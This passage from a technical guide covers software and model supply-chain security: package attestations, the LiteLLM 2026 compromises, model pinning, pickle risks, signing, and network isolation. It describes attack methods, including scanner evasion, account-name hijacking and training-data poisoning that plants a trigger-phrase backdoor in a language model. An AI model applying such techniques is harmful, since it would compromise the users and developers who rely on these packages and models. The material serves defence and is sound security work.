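  --repository https://github.com/python-attrs/attrs \
  "pypi:${FILE}"
```

The command fails if the file's attestation comes from another repository, but it doesn't specify the workflow, so it is a looser check than the one for Cilium. The tool is experimental, and its commands may change.

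Reviewers can check publishers' identities if the team uses pylock.toml, which can record the publisher of each file. For the package called packaging, the record consists of the repository pypa/packaging, the workflow publish.yml and the environment "pypi". If those lines change or disappear in an update, the reviewer should find out why before merging it. When users have no published identity to rely on, PyPI suggests that they can treat the first one they see as the expected one and investigate any change. This doesn't help if the first release they see is already malicious.

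PyPI's website now points out such changes. Since November 2026, each project has had a security tab, and PyPI (2026) describes a release as having "full provenance" when every file in it has an attestation. Pogorelec (2026), in *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, lists four situations that trigger a warning:

- Only some of the release's files have attestations.
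- Files in one release come from different repositories or build systems.
- The release comes from a different repository or workflow than an earlier one.
- A project that used to provide attestations has stopped.

Some of these warnings will be false alarms, because projects change their names and move repositories. PyPI designed the new pages after learning from interviews that people didn't understand the old ones. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports that users couldn't tell from an attestation label alone what it proved, and that most users cared more about whether a package was useful than whether it was secure. The warnings also don't help automated jobs, which never open the web page.

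### Controlling which programs staff computers can run

Binary allowlisting checks software at the moment it starts. A binary is a program in the form that a computer runs directly, and the computer refuses any binary that isn't on the organisation's list. Windows has a built-in feature for this called App Control, and Santa is a common choice for Macs. An organisation would usually set it up as follows:

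1. Run the tool in a monitoring mode for a few weeks to record which programs people use.
2. Approve programs from known companies by their signing certificates, so that updates keep working. Approve unsigned tools by hash.
3. Switch the tool to blocking, starting with a small group of staff.
4. Give staff a quick way to request new programs.

Approving software by certificate is convenient but allows everything the company signs, including a malicious update if someone compromises its build system. Approving by hash is stricter, but somebody has to approve every new version. Developers are the hardest group to cover because they compile new programs all day, and each one has a new hash.

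Most allowlisting tools also don't examine the scripts that approved programs run. This matters for machine learning because Python is an approved program on any data scientist's computer. The LiteLLM malware was Python code, so a tool that checked only binaries would have allowed Python to run it.

Anthropic requires developers to sign their commits in repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, and some changes there need additional reviews. Its build pipeline verifies signatures using the SLSA framework. Staff computers use binary allowlisting alongside software that watches for suspicious behaviour. Someone who stole a developer's password would still need a signing key to change the protected code, and malware that reached a laptop would have to run inside an approved program.

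Anthropic says only that the allowlisting and monitoring block "less sophisticated malware", which is a fair description given the gap for scripts. Its report doesn't give an SLSA level or explain how Anthropic identifies approved programs, so outsiders can't judge how strict the checks are. The report also lists reducing exceptions and bypasses as remaining work. Exceptions tend to accumulate on allowlists because adding one is the fastest way to help a colleague whose program won't start.

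### What signing would have revealed in March 2026

LiteLLM didn't use trusted publishing before the March attack, so its PyPI releases had no attestations. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) notes that PyPI's public records identify the publisher only for uploads with an attestation. By that account, nobody could have told from the records that someone other than LiteLLM's build system had uploaded version 1.82.7. Adopting trusted publishing would have taken some work, because LiteLLM released its software through CircleCI, which isn't among the build services that PyPI normally accepts.

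If LiteLLM had already made the change, each earlier release would have had an attestation from its release workflow. The two malicious versions would have had none, because the attackers uploaded them directly with a stolen token. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, a blog post prompted by an attack of this kind, argues that users of pylock.toml would have noticed the difference. A pull request that updated LiteLLM would have removed the lines identifying the publisher.

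Nesbitt reports that in the earlier Ultralytics attack, the first malicious releases came from the project's own workflow and had valid attestations, while the later ones were uploaded with a leaked token and had none. This difference helped investigators tell the two groups apart. The attack also shows that adopting trusted publishing doesn't disable old tokens, so maintainers should revoke them when they switch.

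A missing attestation would have protected few of the people who installed LiteLLM that day. Machines that automatically fetched the newest version used pip or uv, which would have installed it without checking for one. But teams that reviewed changes to their lock files would have had a good reason not to upgrade. Someone might also have reported the malware sooner, especially if a monitoring service had been tracking popular packages that lost their attestations.

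Trusted publishing could have helped more than attestations, because the attackers would have had no PyPI token to steal. But this would have worked only if LiteLLM had also separated its security scan from its release job. If the poisoned scanner had run in a job that was allowed to request identity tokens, the malware could have requested one and published a release with a valid attestation through the trusted workflow. LiteLLM now keeps testing and release in separate repositories, which makes such an attack harder.

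## How a validly signed release came to carry malware

LiteLLM made many changes after the March attack, including the separate release repository. On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a credential stealer through the new release system, which signed it like any other release.

### What LiteLLM changed after March

The March attackers had uploaded their files with a stolen PyPI token, so LiteLLM set out to make stolen tokens less useful. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the October attack, lists the main changes. LiteLLM moved its releases to a repository called project-releaser, adopted trusted publishing on PyPI, signed its container images, and made its Docker Hub version tags impossible to repoint. It also ran build jobs in isolated environments and named "Prevent release tampering" as one of the new system's principles.

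The company also looked harder for flaws in its code. By May, LiteLLM was paying outsiders for bug reports and automatically scanning every proposed change. Dholakia and Jaffer's *August Townhall Updates* counted 79 security fixes in one month and announced a new Director of Security.

Normally, an authorised engineer started a release and a second person approved it from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. A thief with stolen passwords could not have used that account from elsewhere.

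### From a leaked key to the owner's account

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and open pull requests. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys to revoke, but they never revoked the master key. Overwriting the commit could not undo the leak, because anyone might already have copied the key from the old commit, which Wang links to on GitHub.

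On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform. The agents there needed a GitHub token to open pull requests, and LiteLLM had given them one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation, which holds all the company's repositories. An owner can change any repository and most security settings. A service account that could only open pull requests would have been enough.

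GitHub usually requires owners to confirm their identity again before they make sensitive changes. The type of token made things worse because GitHub skips this check for tokens from its command-line tool, which are issued after two-factor authentication.

The attacker then added workflows to LiteLLM's internal repositories that collected any secrets available to build jobs. These included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer privileges. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and searched them mainly for keys to AI models. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) dates the workflows to 11 days before the malicious release. An alert about unfamiliar workflows could have exposed the attacker in that time.

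### How the attacker published version 1.107.0

The attacker first proposed a change to project-releaser that would make it fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. The approval rules on project-releaser blocked the proposal, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable the rules and pushed the change directly.

The release still needed approval, but LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule earlier that week so that it could publish more often and add bug fixes to older versions. Under the new rule, any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

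Wang points out that someone with an owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway. That is probably right, since the attacker had just disabled other rules in the same way. Wang thinks the attacker used several identities to leave fewer suspicious entries in the audit log. Removing the stricter rule would have meant one more noticeable change, but nobody had reacted in time to the first one. The plan also seems to have begun before the rule was relaxed, because the web domain that received the stolen data was registered on 13 October.

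Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, traced the malware to one extra line in the settings for maturin, the tool that builds LiteLLM's packages:

```
data = "cook"
```

This line made maturin copy a folder called cook into every wheel, and pip then put the folder's three files in site-packages. The startup hook cook.pth ran the stealer in cook.py, which took the model providers' keys from the LiteLLM gateway's database as well as the usual keys and passwords. The third file, sitecustomize.py, which Python also runs whenever it starts, opened a backdoor. Every hour, the backdoor read a server address from a file on GitHub, then downloaded and ran code from that server.

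PyTorchKR gives these exposure times for 21 October:

| Source | Malicious files | Available (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | All seven wheels of 1.107.0 | 11:39:51 to 13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
| GitHub's container registry | Three images, each under four tags | 11:46:56 to 13:51 | 2 h 4 min |
| Docker Hub | Images under four tags | 11:46:56 to 14:20 | 2 h 33 min |

The four tags were `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, so people who had never asked for version 1.107.0 could still receive it. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 14:20 as the end of exposure for both container registries, which is the safer limit for anyone checking old logs. LiteLLM learned of the malware shortly before 13:00 UTC (6 a.m. Pacific time). The images stayed up longer than the PyPI package because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to its Docker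 registry.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, or roughly 475 a minute, compared with about 780 a minute in March. More users may have pinned LiteLLM or adopted a cooldown by then, but the rate also depends on the time of day and on LiteLLM's overall traffic.

The attacker began testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, checking which AI models each account could use. Martin reports that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

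### What the signature showed

*pypi litellm 1.93.0*, a copy of the notes for an earlier release, gives a command for checking an image with cosign. If a user had run that command on the malicious image, cosign would have confirmed that the signature matched both the image and LiteLLM's public key.

That result would have been correct, because LiteLLM's release system had signed that exact image and nobody had altered it since. But the signature covered only the finished image. It did not show which repository the code had come from, or whether the engineers whose accounts started and approved the release had done so themselves, so a careful user had no reason to reject the image.

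Checks on the PyPI package would probably have passed too, because the release came from the usual repository and workflow. Any attestation would have named the expected publisher, so a reviewer who compared the release with the previous one would have seen no change in publisher.

SLSA provenance, which LiteLLM had been planning to add since the spring, might have revealed the attack, but only if it recorded the repository that supplied the code and users checked that entry. Because project-releaser fetches LiteLLM's code from another repository, provenance that named only project-releaser would have looked normal.

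### The change to keyless signing

LiteLLM replaced its image signing key on 23 October. Users who had been checking images against the old key had to decide whether to trust the new one, but LiteLLM took a week to add the new key's fingerprint to its incident report and announce that GitHub now showed the commit containing the key as verified.

On 15 November, LiteLLM announced that it had switched to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) gives the workflow identity that users should now expect:

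```
https://github.com/BerriAI/project-releaser/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main
```

Keyless signing would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker changed the project-releaser repository itself. If that change was on the main branch, as seems likely, the malicious image would have carried this identity and passed the check.

The switch does mean that thieves have no stored key to copy, and that LiteLLM won't have to persuade its users to accept another new key if it is broken into again.

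Users could make the check stricter by also verifying the commit that the workflow ran from. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub workflows record this commit, and cosign can compare it with an expected value through the option `--certificate-github-workflow-sha`. If users had accepted only commits that LiteLLM had reviewed, they would have rejected the October image, because the attacker's change created a new commit. LiteLLM would have to publish the approved hash somewhere that an attacker with a stolen GitHub token couldn't change it, and users would need a new hash after every change to project-releaser.

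### Which controls failed and which held

LiteLLM's security controls turned out to depend heavily on one account, although LiteLLM had said in its first report that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

| Control | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Revoking leaked keys | Failed, as the master key still worked after 136 days |
| Approval rules on project-releaser | Blocked the first attempt, until the attacker disabled them with the owner's token |
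| Approval of releases by a second person | Failed, because the attacker had two engineers' tokens |
| Trusted publishing | Left no PyPI token to steal, but accepted the altered release |
| Image signing | Produced a valid signature on malware |
| Fixed version tags on Docker Hub | Were no obstacle to a new version, or to moving `latest` |
| Private registry for enterprise customers | Held, and its users were unaffected |

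The approval rules, the release approval and the workflow all belonged to one GitHub organisation, whose owner could change any of them. Moving releases to a separate repository protected them from a poisoned test job, which was the problem in March, but not from someone who controlled both repositories.

Users who had pinned an earlier version by hash, or whose installers waited three days before installing a new release, avoided the malware without having to judge the signature.

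### What the remedies would cost

LiteLLM had suspended its own version of hardware-bound approval to publish more quickly. A stronger version would have to work outside GitHub, so that the owner's token couldn't switch it off. For example, LiteLLM could keep a signing key on a hardware device that signs only when someone touches it. An attacker could then still publish an image but couldn't sign it remotely. Someone would have to be at the device for every release, including an urgent fix at night, and would need to inspect the release before approving it. Even then, this would protect only users who check signatures.

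Removing standing owner tokens would probably have made the biggest difference. An automated tool can use a credential that covers only a few repositories and actions, and staff can obtain owner access for an hour when they need it. The master key would then only have let the attacker open pull requests under a limited account. This approach takes some setup work for each tool and delays owner access in an emergency.

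With separate release accounts, the two engineers' everyday tokens could not have approved a release. Staff would have to maintain the extra accounts and never use them for ordinary work, or build jobs might hold those accounts' tokens too. LiteLLM could also move project-releaser to a second GitHub organisation with different owners, to limit the damage from an owner's stolen token. A small company may struggle to find enough people to own both organisations separately.

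Alerts on changed repository rules are easy to set up, but someone has to respond to them. The malicious release came out at 4:40 a.m. Pacific time, and LiteLLM took more than an hour to find out about it. An alert would therefore have to wake someone, or automatically hold all releases until a person had looked at the change. The alerting system should also run outside the GitHub organisation, since an attacker with owner access could otherwise turn it off.

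Reproducible builds, which give an identical file every time, would have let outsiders detect the malware by rebuilding the release. Singh found neither the cook folder nor the extra line in any public commit, so wheels rebuilt from the public code would have had different hashes from the published ones.

Making LiteLLM's builds reproducible would take considerable work, because the developers would have to fix the version of every build tool and remove details such as build times, for seven wheels across three operating systems. Singh's comparison also found harmless differences in four files in the release, which had a line about the README that was missing from the public code. LiteLLM's genuine releases contained the same edits, so a strict comparison would have raised false alarms about them too. Someone would also have to rebuild the package before users installed it.

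It would take much less work to list the files in each new wheel and stop the release if an unexpected startup hook appears. This check would have caught both version 1.107.0 and March's version 1.82.8, provided it ran somewhere the attacker didn't control.

### How a poisoned package reached OpenAI's signing workflow

Attackers can also threaten a signing system without taking over the organisation that runs it. On 31 March 2026, a GitHub workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million weekly downloads, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group that had hijacked a maintainer's npm account.

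The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas as OpenAI's software. With a copy, the attackers could have signed their own programs as OpenAI's on any computer. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably didn't steal the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job loaded the certificate. OpenAI found no sign of misuse but decided to revoke the certificate. After 8 May, older versions of the Mac apps would get no more updates and might stop working.

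OpenAI could give its users four weeks because macOS doesn't rely on the developer's signature alone. By default, it also blocks downloaded apps that Apple hasn't notarised, or checked and approved. OpenAI stopped new notarisations under the old certificate, so macOS would have blocked any new app a thief signed with it unless the user overrode the warning. People who installed LiteLLM with pip had no comparable second check by an outside company.

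OpenAI traced the problem to two settings in the workflow. The workflow referred to an action by a movable tag instead of a commit hash, and it set no minimum age for new packages. The malicious Axios versions were available for only a few hours, so even a one-day minimum would have kept them out. Teams can reduce the risk further by building the app in one job and signing it in a separate job that loads the certificate and downloads no outside packages.

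## Pinning and signing models and datasets

When a training script loads a model by name, a library downloads it from a hub, much as pip downloads a package. The model is therefore a dependency of the pipeline, but Python lock files don't list it. Its name may appear only in a line of the script or as a default setting inside someone else's library. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and cites research that found that dependencies on models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

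### Fixing a model or dataset to one commit

Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository. By default, the library downloads the newest commit on the main branch, so the owner, or anyone who steals the owner's token, can change what the script receives. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens.

The `revision` option fixes the download to one commit. In this example the names are invented and the hashes shortened:

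```
from datasets import load_dataset
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

MODEL_COMMIT = "3f1c…"   # use the full 40-character hash
DATA_COMMIT = "a97e…"

tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(
    "AIOrg/Translator_v1", revision=MODEL_COMMIT)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "AIOrg/Translator_v1", revision=MODEL_COMMIT)
data = load_dataset("AIOrg/support-chats", revision=DATA_COMMIT)
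```

The tokenizer, which splits text into the model's input units, needs its own pin because the script loads it separately. The `revision` argument also accepts a branch or tag name, so a reviewer should check that the value is a hash.

A commit fixes only the files in the repository, and some datasets are mostly lists of links to images or pages on other websites. *Sentry* cites research showing that an attacker can take over an expired web address on such a list and change the data there. The commit hash stays the same because the list has not changed. A team that uses such a dataset should keep its own copy of the data or record a hash for every item when it first collects them. Neither measure protects against items that were altered before the team collected them.

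### How attackers can reuse an abandoned account name

Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name. When an owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker could exploit this.

Suppose a company called DentalAI publishes a model and later deletes its account. Scripts that use the model stop working. If an attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model under the old model's name, the scripts start working again but load the attacker's model.

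The attack is harder to notice if DentalAI transfers the model to another company before deleting its account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so users' code keeps working and they have no reason to change it. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same code fetches the malicious model.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found a model whose owner had deleted their account. They then registered the account name themselves and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's machine and takes commands from it. Both services ran the uploaded model. On Vertex AI, they reached only a dedicated container with limited access, while on Azure they obtained the permissions of the machine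 serving the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models with names that someone else could reuse.

Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but say the risk remains for anyone who downloads models by name alone.

A pinned commit prevents this attack because the new repository doesn't contain that commit. The download fails, which causes an outage but doesn't load malware. If the attacker re-uploads the original history, the pinned commit still refers to the original files. Pinning still depends on the hub to serve the right files for a commit, so for production Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and copying it to storage the team controls. They also recommend searching code for model names, including in comments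 and default settings.

### Model files that run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can run code when a program opens the file. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to Python functions. An attacker can use such a call to run a system command. The command runs while the model is loading, with all the privileges of the training job, even if the script never uses the model.

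PyTorch has long used pickle to save weights, often in files ending in .pt, .pth or .bin. (These .pth files are unrelated to the startup hooks with the same extension.) Setting `weights_only=True` in `torch.load` restricts the file to a short list of operations needed to rebuild weights, and newer versions of PyTorch do this by default.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only data. Each file starts with a list of the names, shapes and positions of the weight arrays, and the rest is numbers. As Hive Security points out, the format has no mechanism for calling a function. With `use_safetensors=True`, the model's `from_pretrained` call raises an error if the repository has no safetensors file, instead of falling back to pickle.

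A model repository can contain unsafe code even if the weights are safe. Some models come with Python files that define an unusual architecture, and the option `trust_remote_code=True` downloads and runs them. A team that needs such a model should read the code first and pin it. The `revision` option pins code in the model's own repository. If the model's settings refer to code in another repository, the team needs to pin that code separately with `code_revision`.

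A library can also turn data into code after reading it, for example by calling a function named in a settings file. Unit 42 reported that attackers could use model files to exploit flaws in Nvidia's NeMo library, a Salesforce library and the code for an image model called FlexTok. All three now have fixes, so libraries that load models need security updates as much as any other package.

### What scanners catch and miss

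A model scanner typically reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and looks for calls to dangerous functions, which catches straightforward attacks. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite one search that found more than a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, but report that traditional antivirus programs often miss malicious models.

An attacker can get past a scanner's list of dangerous functions by calling an unlisted function that runs commands indirectly. An attacker can also put the malicious instruction first and deliberately damage the rest of the file. Python executes the instructions as it reads them, so the malware runs before Python reaches the damage. A scanner that expects a complete file, however, may fail without producing a result.

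An approval mark on a model hub or cloud service may apply to a model's name rather than its files. On Vertex AI, a green tick meant that Google had verified that the model could be deployed. The tick remained after the original owner had gone, and then applied to whatever researchers uploaded under the same name.

Accepting only safetensors files is therefore safer, with the scanner as an additional check. If a model exists only as a pickle file, someone can convert it once, on an isolated machine without credentials. Online conversion services are risky because attackers have targeted them, as Meiklejohn and colleagues note.

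### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A pinned commit ensures that a team gets the same files every time, but doesn't show who made them. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard way for the publisher to sign the files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which works for models of any type and size.

A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer. If the publisher signed each one separately, someone could combine validly signed files from different versions, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. OMS avoids this by signing one list of all the files:

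1. The signing program computes the hash of every file in the model's directory.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check the signature in one file, called a Sigstore bundle.

If the files are f₁ to fₙ and their paths are p₁ to pₙ, the manifest and signature are:

M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))}

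s = Sign(private key, M)

To check the model, a user verifies s, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with M. The check fails if any file is changed, missing or added. The bundle is separate from the model, so signing doesn't alter the model's files.

Publishers need to sign a model's small text files as well as its weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined an attack that changes the template placed around a user's request but not the weights, so a signature on the weights alone stays valid. The paper concludes that signing the whole release and verifying the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but that few open model hubs do this.

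### Signing a model and checking the signature

The commands below follow Red Hat's demonstration on Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM, with the signing tool pinned to the version described in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Git LFS, Git's extension for large files, must be installed first, or the download will contain short placeholders instead of the weights.

```
pip install model-signing==1.1.1
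git clone https://huggingface.co/ibm-granite/granite-3.2-2b-instruct
rm -rf granite-3.2-2b-instruct/.git
model_signing sign granite-3.2-2b-instruct
```

The third line removes Git's own records, which aren't part of the model. The last line opens a login page, and the program then signs the model as the person who logs in and saves the bundle as model.sig. Anyone who knows that identity can check the model:

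```
model_signing verify granite-3.2-2b-instruct \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity foo@example.com \
  --identity_provider https://github.com/login/oauth
```

The program prints "Verification succeeded". When Red Hat deleted config.json and ran the check again, it failed with the message "Signature mismatch".

The signature in this example belongs to whoever copied the model, not to IBM. A team can sign the models it has reviewed this way and let its training and serving machines accept only those. For IBM's own signature, IBM tells users to expect the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's login service. As with packages and container images, a check that accepted any valid identity would also accept an attacker's.

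OMS works with several kinds of key:

| Method | What the user must know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | The signer's identity and login provider | Puts the signer's identity in a public log |
| Certificate | Which certificate authority to trust | The publisher must protect a long-lived key |
| Plain key | The publisher's public key | Nothing ties the key to a name, and every user needs a new one after a theft |

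Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default because its log makes it hard to give one user a different model from everyone else. The altered model would also need a signature, which a publisher monitoring the log could notice. Certificates suit companies that already run their own certificate authority, and either certificates or plain keys suit clusters that can't reach Sigstore's public services. The signing tool also supports keys stored on hardware devices.

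### How long it takes to hash a large model

Nearly all the cost of signing or checking a large model comes from hashing it. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured this on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Size | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1 second |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 2 min 47 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 min 21 s |

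Signing added less than a second to the hashing time in each case, and checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds. The program divided large files into pieces C₁ to Cₙ, hashed the pieces in parallel and combined the results as H(H(C₁)‖…‖H(Cₙ)), where ‖ means joining the hashes end to end. Hashing the 8B model was so quick because the model fitted in memory. The two larger models didn't, so disk speed limited hashing speed.

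Hashing a model as it downloads avoids reading the disk a second time. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, tested this with 140 gigabytes of data, which took about 37 minutes to download. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. The test machine's disk was fairly slow, and a faster one would reduce the delay. The commands above hash files already on disk, so a team using them should expect this kind of delay whenever the model doesn't fit in memory.

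Checking a model straight after download leaves time for someone to alter it on disk before it runs. *Sentry* closes this gap by hashing the model on the GPU as it loads, up to 269 times faster than the CPU program it was compared with. For datasets, it attaches a hash to each item, so a training job can check a shuffled batch of items from several sources. Sentry is a research system, and it assumes that the machine running the check is secure.

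### Why hubs are a good place to start

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that publishers should start signing models now because attackers are already exploiting the open model ecosystem. They respond to the objection that the tools are changing too quickly by proposing to build signing into the model hubs, so that it doesn't depend on any particular training framework. Another objection is that any workable solution would cost too much, which they largely answer with their measurements.

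Past experience supports starting with the hubs, because few publishers seem willing to do the extra work of signing models themselves. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with GPG, an older system that requires each person to manage a key, but research cited in the paper found signatures on fewer than 2% of models.

Kaggle, Google's data science site, has tested signing models for the people who upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle confirms the uploader's identity, obtains a short-lived certificate from Sigstore and signs the model during the upload. The model's page then shows that it is signed. This would expose an account that imitates Meta's name, but not a thief who had taken over Meta's own account, because Kaggle would sign the thief's upload as Meta's. Users also have to trust Kaggle to confirm identities correctly.

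### Who signs models and who checks them

Nvidia has gone furthest among the hubs in signing models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Elsewhere, Nvidia describes signing all models as an eventual goal, possibly because the catalogue also contains other publishers' models.

Nvidia signs models with a certificate just before publishing them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. It suggests signing at both points. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes signing automatically when the training program saves the model, which would leave an insider very little time to alter it.

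Users can download Nvidia's certificate from the same service that supplies the models, so a team should save a copy and investigate any change to the certificate. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* also explains that the company's ready-made serving containers automatically check the hashes of their model files, but users must check the signature themselves.

IBM supplies signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Publishers on Hugging Face can upload a signature bundle with their model without any support from the hub. As with Python packages, a signature protects only those who check it, and Kliukovkin found that users still had to check signatures manually at download.

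Rules for container images don't necessarily protect models, because KServe, a widely used program for serving models on Kubernetes, often downloads the model after the cluster has approved the container. A tool like Kyverno can therefore approve a correctly signed serving image without checking the model it will load. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check the model's signature and hash during the download. KServe would not start the model if the signature were missing or the check crashed, since an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise bypass the check by deleting the signature.

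The proposal includes the hash because a valid signature doesn't show that a model is the latest version, or even the right model. An attacker could substitute an older release with a known flaw, and its signature would still be genuine. CoSAI says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is true of the files if users check them, but the distributor could still choose which signed version to supply unless the hash is pinned.

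KServe's proposal was still under review when Kliukovkin wrote, but teams have other options. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that checks a model in the cluster's storage against a named identity before the serving program starts. A team can also package the model as a container image and refer to it by digest. The cluster then keeps the image on each machine. In Kliukovkin's test, this cut the time to start another copy of a 140-gigabyte model from 40.7 minutes to 11.7 seconds, though the first start took about twice as long as an ordinary download. Image-checking tools may need extra configuration to recognise models packaged this way.

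### Compressed copies of signed models

Many people run quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the original publisher usually makes the quantised file, and its hash differs from the original's, so the publisher's signature no longer applies. If that person signs the new file, the signature shows who made it but not that it is faithful to the original.

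In principle, a user could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. The format has no place to record how the conversion program was built, and small differences in the program's arithmetic change the output.

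The obstacle is mostly missing information. For four repositories, the published details weren't enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight files they tried. One compiler setting also made the output identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Publishers could therefore make their quantised models checkable by using that setting and recording the others. Until they do, a team that has verified the original weights can quantise them itself and sign the result.

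### Poisoned data, backdoors and training provenance

A signature shows that the weights haven't changed since someone signed them, but it doesn't show how the model will behave. If an attacker poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain phrase, an honest publisher may sign the model without knowing about the attack. An attacker can also design weights that behave normally until someone quantises them, and repeating the quantisation exactly would reproduce the harmful model.

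Signed training provenance would record how the publisher made the model. The company adapting a language model to answer customers' questions could record the base model's hash, the hash of each dataset, the commit of the training code and the identity of the training job. If a dataset was later found to be poisoned, the company could search its records for every model trained on it. It could also refuse to deploy models trained on unapproved data.

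CoSAI describes a gradual approach with three levels of maturity:

1. The publisher signs the finished model.
2. Signatures link the model to its dependencies, such as a base model and its datasets.
3. Signed records describe the training process and the model's properties, and automated rules use them to decide which models may run.

The signers described above are mostly at level 1. OMS can list datasets in a manifest, but when Maruseac and colleagues introduced it in June 2025, support for additional details such as training data sources was still to come.

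Publishers may not want to reveal their training data, even to prove something about it. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a publisher compute a short value, called a commitment, from the whole dataset and publish it with the model. The publisher can later prove that an item was or wasn't in that dataset without revealing the others. In their tests, a commitment to 100 million items took 96 seconds to compute, and each proof took tens of microseconds. The method only matches identical items, so a proof that one photograph was absent wouldn't rule out a slightly cropped copy.

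Provenance also depends on the publisher's honesty, since a publisher could commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one. Meiklejohn and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a model came from particular data, but no existing method is practical for large models. Training inside hardware that signs a record of the data it receives would make the record harder to falsify, but the record would still list a poisoned dataset as an ordinary input until someone discovered the poison.

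## Isolating machines and filtering their outbound traffic

A user who checked the signature on LiteLLM's October image would have run the malware anyway. How much the malware could then steal depended on which secrets the machine could reach and which addresses it could connect to. A team can limit both, but the rules stay manageable only if it first groups machines that need similar connections.

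### Dividing the pipeline into network zones

A network zone is a group of machines that share the same rules for incoming and outgoing connections, with a firewall at the edge to enforce them. In a public cloud, each zone can be a separate private network. The company that is adapting a language model to answer its customers' questions might use five:

| Zone | What runs there | Connections it may start |
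|---|---|---|
| Download | Jobs that fetch and check outside files | Package registries, model hubs, the internal mirror |
| Build | Tests, packaging and releases | The mirror, the code host, the company's container registry |
| Training | Data cleaning, training and model tests | The mirror, internal storage, the experiment tracker |
| Serving | The finished model | Model storage, the logging service, named outside tools |
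| Research | Notebooks and early experiments | Most of the internet, but no private data or production machines |

Most firewalls track each connection and allow replies on it, so the serving machines can answer customers without being allowed to open outbound connections to them. If the company uses another firm's model to grade test answers, the test jobs need their own outbound rule, because under a shared rule every training job could connect to that firm too.

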